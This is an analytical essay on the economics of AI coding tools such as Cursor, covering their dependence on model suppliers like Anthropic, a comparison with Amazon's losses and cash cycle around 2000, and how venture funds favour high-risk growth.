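Coding tools have weak network effects. Teams may share instructions and settings, which helps colleagues but gives a developer at another company no reason to join. Outside software that connects to the tool could create a wider network effect, since more users would attract more connections. But Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software, lets different tools use the same connections, so a startup and its competitors can all adopt it instead of building their own networks.

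### Developers' usage data

When a developer accepts, rewrites or throws away an agent's change, the company gets an example of what good work looks like, which it can use to train its own model. Startups that hire contractors to help train AI models told Au-Yeung that buying a recorded one-hour session could cost as much as $500.

An hour of a user's ordinary work is worth far less as data than an hour of a contractor's session. Contractors can target exactly what a model needs to learn, while another hour of routine bug fixes adds little to the many already collected. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or about 87 hours a month. At $500 an hour, each user's data would be worth more than $43,000 a month, which is implausible. But even data worth about 29 cents an hour would justify losing $25 a month on a user with those hours.

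The company also needs its customers' permission to train on their work, and the money to train a model. Cursor had collected data for more than two years before it launched Composer in October 2025. Some users liked Composer for quick tasks but kept larger models for harder ones, Au-Yeung reports. Elon Musk later said that training on a large amount of Cursor data had greatly improved SpaceX's Grok model, according to 鲍. Musk had an interest in praising the data because his company had agreed terms to buy Cursor, but his statement is still some evidence that the data is valuable to a model maker.

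Cursor's rivals, however, have similar data. Anthropic gets it from Claude Code and OpenAI from its coding agent, Codex. But Cursor may have some data that they lack. Its users choose among several companies' models, so it can compare how those models perform in the same editor, often for the same developer.

### Cursor's share of the market

Estimates of Cursor's market share vary so widely that they can't all describe the same market. Ramp, a corporate card issuer that publishes data on its customers' spending, reports that 95% of organizations with a supplier in its "AI Coding Tools" category used Cursor in September 2026. Another series attributed to Ramp shows Cursor's share falling from 41% in June 2025 to about 26% in May 2026, with Claude Code near half.

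The likely explanation is that the 95% figure leaves out Claude Code. Businesses pay Anthropic for Claude as a whole, so a card company may not count those payments as coding. For example, the published ranking of AI development tools from Moss (2026), a European spending-management company, covers Cursor, Lovable, Replit and Windsurf, and refers readers to a separate list for Claude. Cursor had about 85% of the spending on those four from January to May, but that share is of little use to an investor judging competition from Anthropic.

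The falling series better matches what Bratton reports, but the series is second-hand, and Ramp's customers are not typical. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) notes that Ramp's broader AI index leans toward venture-funded technology companies. The index also counts paid subscriptions regardless of how much customers use them.

Other measures also put Claude Code well ahead. Amplifying (2026) attributes 83% of identifiable coding-agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code, though that count mixes units and misses private code, where most companies work. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies receive 70% of enterprise spending on AI coding. If the $34 billion is right, Cursor's run-rate of $2.7 billion in mid-2026 was about 8% of the market.

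Cursor's losses had bought it a large business, but apparently not a hold on the market. Its run-rate rose from over $500 million in the summer of 2025 to that $2.7 billion about a year later. If its share of spending fell from 41% to 26% over the same period, the whole market must have grown more than eightfold. Such growth can hide weak retention, because new customers more than replace those who leave.

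### When the supplier is also a rival

Cursor and Anthropic needed each other from the start. Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its executives privately told Cursor's management that the tool was more a research project than a major commercial product, 鲍 reports. By February 2026, Claude Code had run-rate revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Many developers said on social media that they were canceling Cursor and switching to Claude Code.

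A supplier can hurt a reseller by raising the price of the input or by lowering the price of its own product. Economists call this a price squeeze. Suppose an AI model supplier and a startup that resells its model both sell a plan like Cursor's Ultra, with $400 of usage for $200. If the startup pays the supplier's published prices, it loses $200 on a customer who uses the full $400.

Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, according to figures from its *Form S-1* (2026), so it spent 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. That spending included training new models and serving subscribers at a discount, so $1 of usage at published prices almost certainly cost Anthropic less than 48 cents to serve. As a rough upper limit, the $400 of usage would cost it at most $192. At a price of $200, Anthropic would make a small profit, while the startup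 lost $200.

The squeeze also costs the model maker money. If the customer stays with the startup, the model maker collects $400 and earns at least $208 after paying for computing. If the customer moves to the model maker's own plan, it may earn as little as $8. It might still prefer this, because a customer of an independent tool can switch to another company's model by choosing it from a menu. Selling directly protects the model maker's later sales, and the lost profit is part of its cost of acquiring the customer.

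*Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, from Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, attributes Cursor's unpopular price change of June 2025 to Anthropic, which it says had raised costs for its largest customer. Cursor attributed the change to requests that used more tokens. Both explanations could be true, since the cost of a request depends on the supplier's price and the number of tokens.

Suppliers can also withhold a model altogether. Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf during talks about its sale, and OpenAI later withdrew its models from Cursor. Customers worry about this too. Kyle Cesmat, who oversees AI strategy at the crypto exchange Coinbase, told Au-Yeung he feared that Google might stop supplying Cursor and launch its own version.

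If a model supplier starts competing with a startup, the startup can move its spending to another supplier. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Such moves matter to Anthropic because its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But the startup has to find another supplier with a good enough model, and that supplier may also be a rival.

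### Does Anthropic sell Claude Code below cost?

Claude Code's users are valuable customers. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) reports that large companies pay an average of $13 per developer per day, or $260 over twenty working days, up from $6 a day some months earlier. Business users of Claude who don't write code average under $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

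Large companies generally pay for what they use, but individuals can buy flat plans at $20, $100 or $200 a month. Several analysts have estimated how much usage a $200 plan allows. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* cites two estimates from Forbes, one from an internal analysis at Cursor and a later one from another source. SemiAnalysis, which studies the AI and chip industries, found in its own tests in June 2026 that a subscriber on a $200 Claude plan could use $8,000 worth of tokens. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's result for OpenAI.

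| $200 plan | Most it could use in a month | Serving cost per dollar of usage at which a full plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 (Cursor's analysis) | $2,000 | 10 cents |
| Claude, early 2026 (Forbes's other source) | $5,000 | 4 cents |
| Claude, June 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $8,000 | 2.5 cents |
| ChatGPT, June 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $14,000 | 1.4 cents |

The break-even column assumes that all four figures measure usage at published prices. Forbes described the first two as the cost of computing, but Alderson, in *No it doesn't cost Anthropic 5k per Claude Code user*, argues convincingly that Forbes's sources had confused that cost with usage at published prices. A customer who uses $5,000 of tokens at those prices does not cost Anthropic $5,000.

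Even with the mistake corrected, a plan used to its limit avoids a loss only if Anthropic can serve each dollar of usage for 4 cents or less, and its costs are probably higher than that. Most subscribers don't reach the limit, though. The upper bound from Anthropic's accounts is 48 cents per dollar of usage. At that cost, a $200 plan breaks even at about $417 of usage a month. The average developer at a large company uses $260 a month, which would be profitable on the $200 plan but not on the $20 one. Some engineers at Uber reported using $500 to $2,000 a month, which would lose money on either plan unless Anthropic's true costs are well below the upper bound.

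Anthropic very likely loses money on its heaviest subscribers, but the public figures don't show that its plans lose money overall. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, call such plans highly subsidized but say they can still make sense as marketing. They credit part of the recent growth in Codex use to OpenAI's generous resets of customers' usage limits. This pushed Anthropic several times to abandon planned cuts to its own plans. However, they put subscriptions at only 10% of Anthropic's revenue, and its amended filing gives 21% for the first nine months of 2026, so the plans may bring in more than they assumed.

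The answer hardly matters for Cursor, which can't match such plans if it pays published prices. Anthropic can keep offering them for some time. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after about $2 billion of charges for matching donations. But it also has commitments of about $895 billion, including leases, according to the amended filing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these fixed commitments with customers who can leave at any time.

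Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is already close to saturation. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, though few companies of its size have ever grown that fast. If demand weakened, Anthropic could raise prices to protect its margin, which would help independent tools, or cut prices to fill the capacity it has to pay for.

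### What could protect an independent tool

Easy switching hurts Anthropic as well as Cursor. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth that quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each release.

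A tool that offers every leading model can keep its customers through these changes. Developers can switch models without leaving their editor, and their employer keeps one contract and one set of security controls. Anthropic can't easily match this, since it has little reason to sell OpenAI's models. But the advantage lasts only as long as the model makers supply the tool, and OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor shows that they may stop.

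The tool's workflow also offers some protection. A company that has built its code reviews, permissions and budgets around Cursor has more to lose by leaving than a developer who only types instructions into it. Such ties would make it harder to switch tools, which is now easy. Copilot's numbers at very large companies suggest that this can happen, although Copilot also had GitHub's existing contracts to build on.

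Cheaper in-house models reduce a startup's costs and its dependence on suppliers. Other startups can adapt a Chinese model, as Cursor did for Composer, and American computing providers such as Fireworks will run such models without keeping customers' data. A startup can use its own model for routine work and buy from Anthropic or OpenAI only for hard tasks. Price rises then affect it less, and the usage data it has collected becomes more useful.

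But its customers can use the same cheap models. Constantin reports that some companies are leaving Cursor and Claude Code for open-source harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and lets it edit files and run tests, and that this has cut their coding bills by up to 97%. A startup can't charge much for a harness if a free one works as well.

McCardel expects Cursor's fate to depend on which becomes a commodity first, the models or the tools built around them. If several companies sell equally good models, they must compete on price, and an independent tool can keep more of what its customers pay. If one model stays clearly ahead, its maker can take most of that money by charging the tool more or by selling to developers directly. By late 2026 several strong models were available, which favored the independents, but there were also many competing tools.

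## Amazon's losses around 2000 and how far the comparison holds

People who defend the losses of coding startups often point to Amazon, which lost about $3 billion before its first profitable year and later became one of the world's most valuable companies. Amazon's customers could leave as easily as Cursor's, since other online shops were a click away, but most of them came back. However, Amazon's accounts show that its losses were of a different kind from Cursor's and that it came closer to running out of money than its later success suggests.

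### The case for market leadership

Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994 to sell books over the internet, and listed its shares in May 1997. In his first letter to shareholders, reprinted in Amazon's *2001 Annual Report*, he argued that market leadership would bring more revenue, higher profit and better returns on the money invested. Amazon would put growth first for the time being because "scale is central to achieving the potential of our business model".

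In the letter, Bezos also said Amazon would measure what each program returned and drop the ones that returned too little. If it had to choose between making its accounts look good and increasing future cash flows, it would choose the cash flows. He admitted the strategy was risky, since large, established retailers were moving online too.

He measured progress partly by how often customers came back. Repeat customers placed more than 58% of orders in the last quarter of 1997. Two years later they placed 73%, according to Amazon (2000). Over the same period, customer accounts grew from 1.5 million to 16.9 million. That many first-time buyers would normally lower the repeat share, so the increase was good evidence that customers were staying.

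Amazon's filings give the following results, in millions of dollars. The cash flow column starts in 1998.

| Year | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating result | Net result | Operating cash flow | Long-term debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 148 | 19.5% | −33 | −31 | – | 77 |
| 1998 | 610 | 21.9% | −109 | −125 | +31 | 348 |
| 1999 | 1,640 | 17.7% | −606 | −720 | −91 | 1,466 |
| 2000 | 2,762 | 23.7% | −864 | −1,411 | −130 | 2,127 |
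| 2001 | 3,122 | 25.6% | −412 | −567 | −120 | 2,156 |
| 2002 | 3,933 | 25.2% | +64 | −149 | +174 | 2,277 |
| 2003 | 5,264 | 23.9% | +271 | +35 | +392 | 1,945 |
| 2004 | 6,921 | 23.1% | +440 | +588 | +567 | 1,855 |

### What the losses consisted of

Amazon's net losses for 1999 to 2001 add up to $2.7 billion, but its operations used only $341 million of cash in those years. The accounts for 2000 explain much of the difference. Amazon lost $1,411 million that year, including $317 million from running its stores, $100 million from interest, and about $950 million from companies it had bought or invested in. It wrote off what it had paid for some of those companies and recorded its share of the losses at others.

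Amazon paid for those purchases partly in cash and partly in shares. Over the three years it spent about $440 million of cash on acquisitions and investments, and $470 million on warehouses, computers and other equipment. Adding the cash used in operations brings the total to about $1.25 billion, a little under half of the reported losses.

Meanwhile, each customer was becoming more valuable. After paying for the goods, shipping, packing and customer service, Amazon kept about $4 per customer in 1999, $12 in 2000 and $17 in 2001. In 1999 it spent about $16 on marketing for each new account. A new customer would have taken four years to repay that at the 1999 rate, but only about one year at the 2001 rate.

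### How growth supplied cash

Amazon used less cash than it lost partly because customers paid it before it had to pay its suppliers. Its filing for 2004 measures this with the operating cycle, the number of days that a company's money is tied up in a sale:

operating cycle = inventory days + receivable days − payable days

Inventory days are how long goods wait in the warehouse. Amazon sold and replaced its stock 16 times in 2004, so the average item waited about 23 days. Receivable days are how long customers take to pay. Most of Amazon's customers used credit cards, which settle quickly, so three days is a reasonable assumption. Payable days are how long the company takes to pay its suppliers, which was 53 days for Amazon. The cash conversion cycle was therefore 23 + 3 − 53, or minus 27 days.

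At Amazon's 2004 gross margin, an item that sold for $100 cost it about $77.

| Day | What happens | Amazon's cash from this item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier delivers the item | $0 |
| 23 | A customer buys it by card | $0 |
| 26 | The card payment arrives | +$100 |
| 53 | Amazon pays the supplier | +$23 |

Amazon can use the $77 it owes the supplier for 27 days. In 2004 the goods and shipping it sold cost it about $14.6 million a day, so at any time it had the use of roughly $390 million it owed suppliers. At the previous year's sales, the same cycle would have supplied about $295 million, so growth alone added almost $100 million of cash, whether or not the extra sales were profitable.

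If sales had stopped growing, Amazon would have kept the $390 million but gained nothing more. If they had fallen by a fifth, it would have had to pay out nearly $80 million. A similar outflow followed every Christmas, when the bills for the holiday goods came due. Operations brought in $248 million in the last quarter of 2000 and used $407 million in the next.

The slowdown in 2001 shows how much Amazon's cash depended on growth. Working capital is mainly stock and cash minus short-term debts such as unpaid bills. Changes in it supplied $224 million in 1999 and $178 million in 2000, but only $36 million in 2001, as sales growth dropped from 68% to 13%. Amazon was also selling more electronics and more goods abroad, where suppliers wanted their money sooner.

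Growth uses up cash when a business must buy equipment before it can serve more customers. In its 2004 letter to shareholders, Amazon describes an imaginary company whose capacity depends on expensive machines. If the company doesn't grow, it earns $40 million over four years and generates the same amount of cash. If it doubles every year, it earns $150 million but uses up $530 million of cash. A company that builds its own data centers is closer to this example than to Amazon's bookstore.

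### Who paid for the losses

Venture investors paid for almost none of Amazon's losses. By the end of 1996, shareholders had put about $9.5 million into the company, including $8 million from the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. Most of the later money came from bonds.

| Source | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders before the listing | To the end of 1996 | About $9.5 million |
| The listing and other new shares | 1997 | About $57 million |
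| Loan | 1997 | $75 million |
| Bonds paying 10%, due in 2008 | May 1998 | $326 million |
| Convertible bonds paying 4.75%, due in 2009 | February 1999 | $1,250 million |
| Euro convertible bonds paying 6.875%, due in 2010 | February 2000 | $681 million |

Amazon had lost only about $6.5 million by the end of 1996. It was already a public company when it lost the rest of the $3 billion, so its venture investors could sell their shares on the stock market before the largest losses. They no longer needed Amazon to make a profit to get their money back, though not all of them left. John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins was still on the board in early 2005.

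Amazon shareholders' returns depended on when they bought. Adjusted for later share splits, the listing price was $1.50. The shares reached $113 in late 1999 and fell to $5.97 in the third quarter of 2001. At that low, someone who had bought at the listing still had four times their money, while someone who had bought at the peak had lost 95%.

Amazon paid its bondholders their interest, which cost it $139 million in 2001. It also repaid some of them early. In 1999 it spent $178 million buying back part of the bonds it had sold the year before. In 2003 it redeemed another $464 million of debt, according to Amazon (2004).

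### How close Amazon came to running out

Amazon completed the euro bond issue on February 16, 2000, about three weeks before the Nasdaq index peaked. Some lenders already had doubts. Publishers Weekly (2000) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's called Amazon's latest earnings announcement "difficult to interpret" and pointed to signs of falling productivity, but also credited the company with a solid brand.

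Without that bond issue, Amazon would have had about $420 million at the end of 2000 instead of $1.1 billion. Its operations used $407 million over the next three months. Even after saving the interest on those bonds, it would have had very little left by spring unless it had cut its spending much sooner.

Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, published a warning in June 2000 that Amazon's credit was "extremely weak and deteriorating". Amazon had raised $2.8 billion since 1997 and had revenue of $2.9 billion over the same period, News On 6 reported. It still had $1 billion of the money it had raised, so its position was better than that comparison suggests. But Suria argued that Amazon would run out of cash within four quarters unless it raised more or cut its spending sharply, according to Commoncog, a site that publishes business case studies. Bezos called this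 "pure unadulterated hogwash", but Amazon's chief accounting officer had told him that at its current rate the company would not make a profit for decades.

Amazon's shares fell by more than 19% on the day of Suria's report, according to *Street eyes Amazon's credit* (Richtmyer, 2000). The report was only part of the cause. Mary Meeker, a well-known analyst at Morgan Stanley, warned the same day that revenue might disappoint, according to InternetNews' *Lehman Bond Analyst Slays Amazon*.

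The following February, Suria, Tung and Kim (2001) argued in *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* that investors should look at working capital instead of cash, because much of Amazon's cash would soon go to its suppliers. Working capital had fallen from $703 million to $386 million in nine months. They expected it to turn negative during 2001, after which nervous suppliers would demand faster payment. They explained that healthy retailers can run on their suppliers' money because they make a profit and can borrow from a bank when they need to. Amazon had neither a profit nor a bank credit line.

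This was a serious danger because the cycle that supplied Amazon with cash could also drain it. In 2001 its goods and shipping cost about $6.4 million a day. If suppliers had asked for payment ten days sooner, Amazon would have had to find $64 million, and the news might have frightened other suppliers into asking for the same.

Suria and colleagues forecast that Amazon would have $125 million left at the end of 2001, but it had $997 million. The BBC reported that an Amazon spokesman had already dismissed their report as "silly". Suria had described the weakness correctly, but his forecast failed, mainly because suppliers stayed calm and Amazon cut its costs.

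The terms of the bonds also helped. Amazon owed $2.1 billion but had to repay only about $11 million of it between 2002 and 2006, and its lenders couldn't force it to close as long as it paid the interest.

### From the cuts of 2001 to the first annual profit

In January 2001 Amazon announced it would cut about 1,300 jobs. It closed a warehouse in Georgia and customer service centers in Seattle and The Hague. The restructuring brought charges of $182 million, much of it for leases on space and equipment that Amazon no longer used. In *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders*, Bezos (2001) set the goal of a pro forma operating profit in the fourth quarter, which left out restructuring costs, the write-off of acquisitions and staff pay in shares.

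By that measure, the operating loss fell from $317 million in 2000 to $45 million in 2001. Spending on equipment fell from $135 million to $50 million. The cuts coincided with much slower growth, and sales of books, music and video in the United States fell by 1%. The reasons Amazon gave included a weaker economy and its new balance between growth and profit.

Amazon (2002) announced that it had met its goal with a pro forma operating profit of $59 million, on its first quarterly sales of more than $1 billion. It also made its first quarterly net profit, of $5 million. That profit was largely luck, since Amazon would have made a net loss without a currency gain on its euro bonds. Its year-end cash balance was a better sign, at about $100 million more than it had originally projected, according to Associated Press' *Internet retailer Amazon post first quarterly profit ever* (2002).

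In 2003 the same bonds had the opposite effect, as a stronger euro added $140 million to the dollar value of the debt. This held Amazon's first full-year net profit to only $35 million. Operating profit is a clearer measure, and it rose from $64 million in 2002 to $271 million in 2003. Even so, the net profits of 2003 and 2004 together recovered only about a fifth of what Amazon had lost.

Amazon became profitable because its revenue grew much faster than its running costs, including warehouses, marketing, technology and administration. Between 2000 and 2004, revenue grew by 150% while these costs rose by only 14%, so they fell from 35% of revenue to 16%. Amazon did not get there by charging more for each sale, as its gross margin was slightly lower in 2004 than in 2000. Bezos was right that scale mattered, at least for a business with costs like these.

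### Amazon and the coding tools

A coding startup can repeat this only if its sales bring in a gross profit to cover its fixed costs. Amazon's gross margin never fell below 17% between 1997 and 2004, while Cursor's was minus 23% in the quarter to January 2026.

The gap is smaller under stricter accounting. Amazon left the cost of packing, customer service and card fees out of its gross margin, and its 1999 accounts put them under marketing and sales. If it had counted them as direct costs, its margin would have been about 3% in 1999, not far above Cursor's in April 2026, and would have risen to 9% in 2000 and 14% in 2001. Amazon's electronics, tools and kitchenware group had a gross margin of minus 13% in 1999, which improved to 14% in 2001.

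A very thin margin can improve a great deal, as Amazon's did when it filled warehouses it had already built and managed its stock better. A coding tool's inference bill, however, rises with every task, so it needs cheaper models or higher prices to improve its margin. Amazon's American book business was already making a pro forma operating profit in late 1999. Cursor's nearest equivalent is its sales to large companies, which also help pay for a weaker part of the business.

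Coding startups share some of Amazon's advantage in the timing of payments. Individuals pay for a monthly plan in advance, and the startup may pay its model supplier only after they have used it. But late payment can't make up for a large loss on each sale. If a startup with Cursor's margin of minus 23% doubled its run-rate revenue from $1 billion to $2 billion in a year and paid its supplier after 30 days, the growth in its unpaid bills would supply about $100 million, but it would lose around $345 million serving its customers. The timing is worse when large companies pay by invoice after they use the service.

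Amazon's spending also left it with assets it could use for years. In 1999 it added six warehouses in the United States and others in Britain and Germany. Amazon wasted some of that money, as the closure in Georgia showed. But between 2001 and 2004 its sales more than doubled while its warehouse space grew by only about half. A coding startup's main assets are its own models, its usage data and its place in customers' work. The data may keep its value, but a model can fall behind within months, and the startup must then pay to train another.

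Amazon's suppliers had less power over it than Anthropic has over Cursor. Its largest supplier, the book wholesaler Ingram, provided just over 10% of its purchases in 2001, and the top three together provided about 21%, according to Publishers Weekly (2002). Amazon did face a similar threat in 1998, when Barnes & Noble, its main rival in books, agreed to buy Ingram. Barnes & Noble dropped the deal the next year after antitrust officials opposed it. Even if the deal had gone through, Amazon could have bought the same books directly from publishers, as it was increasingly doing. A coding startup that loses access to the best model may have no equally good replacement.

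Amazon and the coding startups have raised money in different markets. Amazon's listed shares helped it sell convertible bonds, since buyers could see what the shares were worth and sell them after converting. Borrowing let its founder keep more of the company, but Amazon had to pay interest through the worst years. A startup such as Cognition sells new shares privately, so it has no interest to pay. In 2026 Cognition raised more than twice as much as Amazon did from its three bond issues. Unlike Amazon's early investors, Cognition's can't sell their shares on a stock exchange if they lose faith in the company.

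On several of these points, Amazon in 2000 looks more like Anthropic than like Cursor. Anthropic's operations bring in cash, and most of its huge net loss in the first half of 2026 came from an accounting charge. But Anthropic's commitments are far larger relative to its revenue than Amazon's were. At the end of 2001, Amazon's commitments, including all its bonds and the interest on them, were $3.7 billion, or about 14 months of sales. Anthropic's are about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

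### The companies that failed

Amazon is famous because it survived, but many companies that followed the same reasoning failed, and people rarely mention them as precedents. Judging a strategy only by the companies that survived is called survivorship bias, and it makes the strategy look safer than it was.

Amazon's own investments show how large the bias can be. It bought stakes in other young internet companies because, Bezos wrote, it believed the internet was a "land rush" that the first to arrive would win. Two of them, Pets.com and the furniture seller living.com, closed in 2000. Kozmo.com, a home-delivery company, closed in 2001, and Amazon lost its entire $60 million investment. Amazon also wrote down its stake in Webvan, an online grocer that went bankrupt that summer.

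From 1999 to 2001 Amazon recorded about $640 million of losses on its stakes in other companies, and a $40 million gain on one of them, HomeGrocer, when Webvan bought it. Few investors knew more about online retail than Amazon or believed more firmly in growing at a loss, but it still lost most of the money it put into other companies.

Bezos later concluded that Amazon had overestimated how quickly it needed to enter new markets. He also thought that a shop selling one kind of product had too few sales to cover its fixed costs. He wrote that Pets.com and living.com might have grown large enough with more time, but investors stopped funding internet companies before they could. Amazon could have kept them going with its own money but decided that this would be an even bigger mistake.

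His explanation fits eToys, an online toy shop that went bankrupt in March 2001, but fits Webvan less well. Webvan sold groceries, a large market in which people buy every week, and charged more for them than it paid. It built expensive automated warehouses in city after city before it had enough customers to keep them busy, and ran out of money. A positive gross margin was therefore not enough to save a company. Amazon had also built too many warehouses, and might have ended the same way if it had tried to sell its euro bonds two months later.

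Amazon's history shows that a company can report heavy losses while its underlying business is getting stronger, and that outsiders can sometimes see this happening. Amazon's pro forma operating loss fell from 26% of sales in the last quarter of 1999 to 6% a year later, and its gross margin rose. Those figures were public a year before its first quarterly profit. Cognition publishes neither its margin nor its losses, so outsiders can't make the same check. Investors also can't learn from Amazon's history how often growth at a loss succeeds, because the companies that failed gave much the same reasons for their losses.

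## How venture funds earn returns and why they favour growth

A venture fund can earn a return without knowing which companies will succeed, provided it owns shares in many and a few succeed on a huge scale. In 1999, for example, few people could have said which of the new online retailers would survive. The fund also has to turn its shares into cash within a limited time, so a company that grows slowly and makes a modest profit is of little use to it.

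### The life of a fund

Pension funds, universities and wealthy families provide much of the money in venture funds. These investors, called limited partners, commit an amount at the start, and the fund's managers, called general partners, collect it as they need it. The managers choose the companies, often join their boards and eventually sell the shares.

Venture funds do most of their buying early. Funds that started in 2023 had 35% of their money left at the end of 2025, according to *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* by Carta, whose software startups and funds use to track who owns what. Selling takes much longer. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) note in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* that a fund's ten-year life typically comes with three years of automatic extensions.

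Managers commonly charge 2% of the committed money each year and keep 20% of the profit, called carry. If investors commit $100 million and pay 2% for ten years, fees total $20 million, leaving $80 million to buy shares. To give investors three times their money, the fund must sell those shares for $350 million, almost 4.4 times what it paid for them. Investors then get $300 million, and the managers get $50 million, a fifth of the $250 million profit.

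### Why a modest profit is not enough

Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a tenth of a company with revenue of $10 million a year. The company makes a profit of 30% of its revenue, grows by 20% a year and pays out all its profit as dividends. Over eight years it pays out $49.5 million. The founder, who owns the other nine-tenths, receives about $44.5 million, but the fund receives just under $5 million, about half of what it paid.

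If someone then buys the company for $150 million, the fund gets another $15 million and ends up with twice its money. That is a very good result for the founder but not for the fund. Investors in Gompers and colleagues' survey wanted an average of 5.5 times their money from an investment, and those who specialized in young companies wanted 7.5 times. If later share sales halve the fund's percentage, the company's value has to rise 15-fold for the fund to make 7.5 times its money. To do that in eight years, the value has to grow by about 40% a year.

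Dividends would do little to close that gap, and investors were particularly willing to concede them in negotiations. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) describes the usual aim of venture funding as continued growth and an eventual exit, rather than early profit. Profit still matters indirectly, because whoever buys the shares at the exit will want to earn something from them.

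The size of a fund also affects which exits are worth having. A fund that owns 10% of a company gets $50 million when the company sells for $500 million. That is half of what investors put into a $100 million fund, but only 1% of what they put into a $5 billion fund.

### A few companies bring in most of the money

Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, keeps a database of most US venture financings since 1992. Its blog, *VC by the Numbers*, reported in July 2023 on companies that had listed, been sold or closed over the previous decade. Of the money invested in these companies, 37% went into investments that lost money and less than 4% into investments that returned ten times or more. Nearly half of the funding rounds lost money.

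Profits are even more concentrated. According to a later post, 5% of the money invested since the early 1990s produced 63% of the profits. These figures leave out companies that are still private, which may include some of the biggest winners.

Older data give a similar picture. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) cites earlier Correlation figures for 2004 to 2013. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) covers startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009.

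| Data | Lost money | Large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation Ventures, decade to 2023, by dollars | 37% | Under 4% made 10 times or more |
| Levine, 2004 to 2013, by round | Almost two-thirds | About 4% made over 10 times |
| Kerr and colleagues, 1985 to 2009, by company | About 55% | 6% made over 5 times |
| Gompers and colleagues, investors' own reports | 24% | 9% made over 10 times |

The investors' own reports seem too favourable. The investors classed 32% of their exits as failures, which is hard to reconcile with losing money on only 24%.

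Even skilled investors can't reliably pick winners. Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested with what those companies eventually returned. The correlation was 0.1, so the scores explained about 1% of the variation in returns. The partners may still have been good at rejecting bad companies, since the comparison covers only those they backed.

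A fund can lose only what it puts into a company, but it can gain hundreds of times that amount. The venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and had made about 320 times its money by 2005. Missing an investment like that costs a fund far more than backing a company that fails.

CFA Institute (2026) illustrates this with 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, twenty-five return 1.8 times their cost, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. That adds up to $217 million, although the institute gives the total as $260 million. The best five investments bring in $122 million, and the other 95 together return the $95 million they cost.

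Owning more companies makes a fund more likely to hold a winner but makes any one winner matter less. Correlation Ventures drew thousands of random portfolios from its data. Those with eight companies had a 28% chance of losing money and a 10% chance of returning at least five times their cost. With 100 companies, the chances fell to 6% and 2%.

Results differ widely between funds too. SaaStr's *How Hard It Is to Be a Great VC* describes an analysis by VenCap, a firm that invests in venture funds, of over 1,900 funds raised between 2000 and 2019. It found that 64% had not doubled their investors' money and 22% had lost some of it. To be among the best, a manager needs at least one very large success, so a company that will probably sell for a moderate price is not much help.

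### A safe plan and a risky plan

A startup might have to choose between two plans. Plan A gives it a 60% chance of selling for $500 million, and plan B gives it a 5% chance of selling for $20 billion. If the plan it chooses fails, its shares are worth nothing. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of thirty such companies, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
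| Expected value of one company | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Fund's share of one success | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Fund's expected total from thirty companies | $900 million | $3 billion |
| Chance that the fund gets nothing | Practically zero | 21% |

The fund does better with plan B. One success brings it $2 billion, more than it would get if all thirty companies succeeded with plan A. The fund has a 79% chance of at least one such success.

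A founder has only one company. Suppose she owns 20% of it and has $1 million in other savings. Plan A gives her a 60% chance of $100 million, and plan B a 5% chance of $4 billion. Plan B has the higher expected value for her too, at $200 million against $60 million, but it leaves her with nothing from the company 95% of the time.

Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth about the same to them. On that assumption, she would give up plan A only for a guaranteed payment of at least $15 million, but would give up plan B for about $500,000. Plan B would need a 33% chance of success to appeal to her as much as plan A. The fund, which judges by expected value, would prefer plan B at any chance above 1.5%.

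Letting founders sell some of their shares early narrows this difference. If she already had another $20 million in the bank, plan B would need only a 20% chance. Investors therefore have a reason to buy some of a founder's shares in a funding round.

The fund is less safe if its companies tend to fail together. *Beyond Picking Winners* (2026) finds that extreme results are more likely once links between startups' outcomes are taken into account, and that spreading investments across markets reduces this risk but does not remove it. In the example, suppose there is an even chance that the whole market does badly and every plan B fails. If the market does well, each plan B has a 10% chance of succeeding. Each plan's overall chance is still 5%, but the fund's chance of getting nothing rises from 21% to 52%. Thirty coding startups that all depend on Anthropic and OpenAI would face this kind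 of risk.

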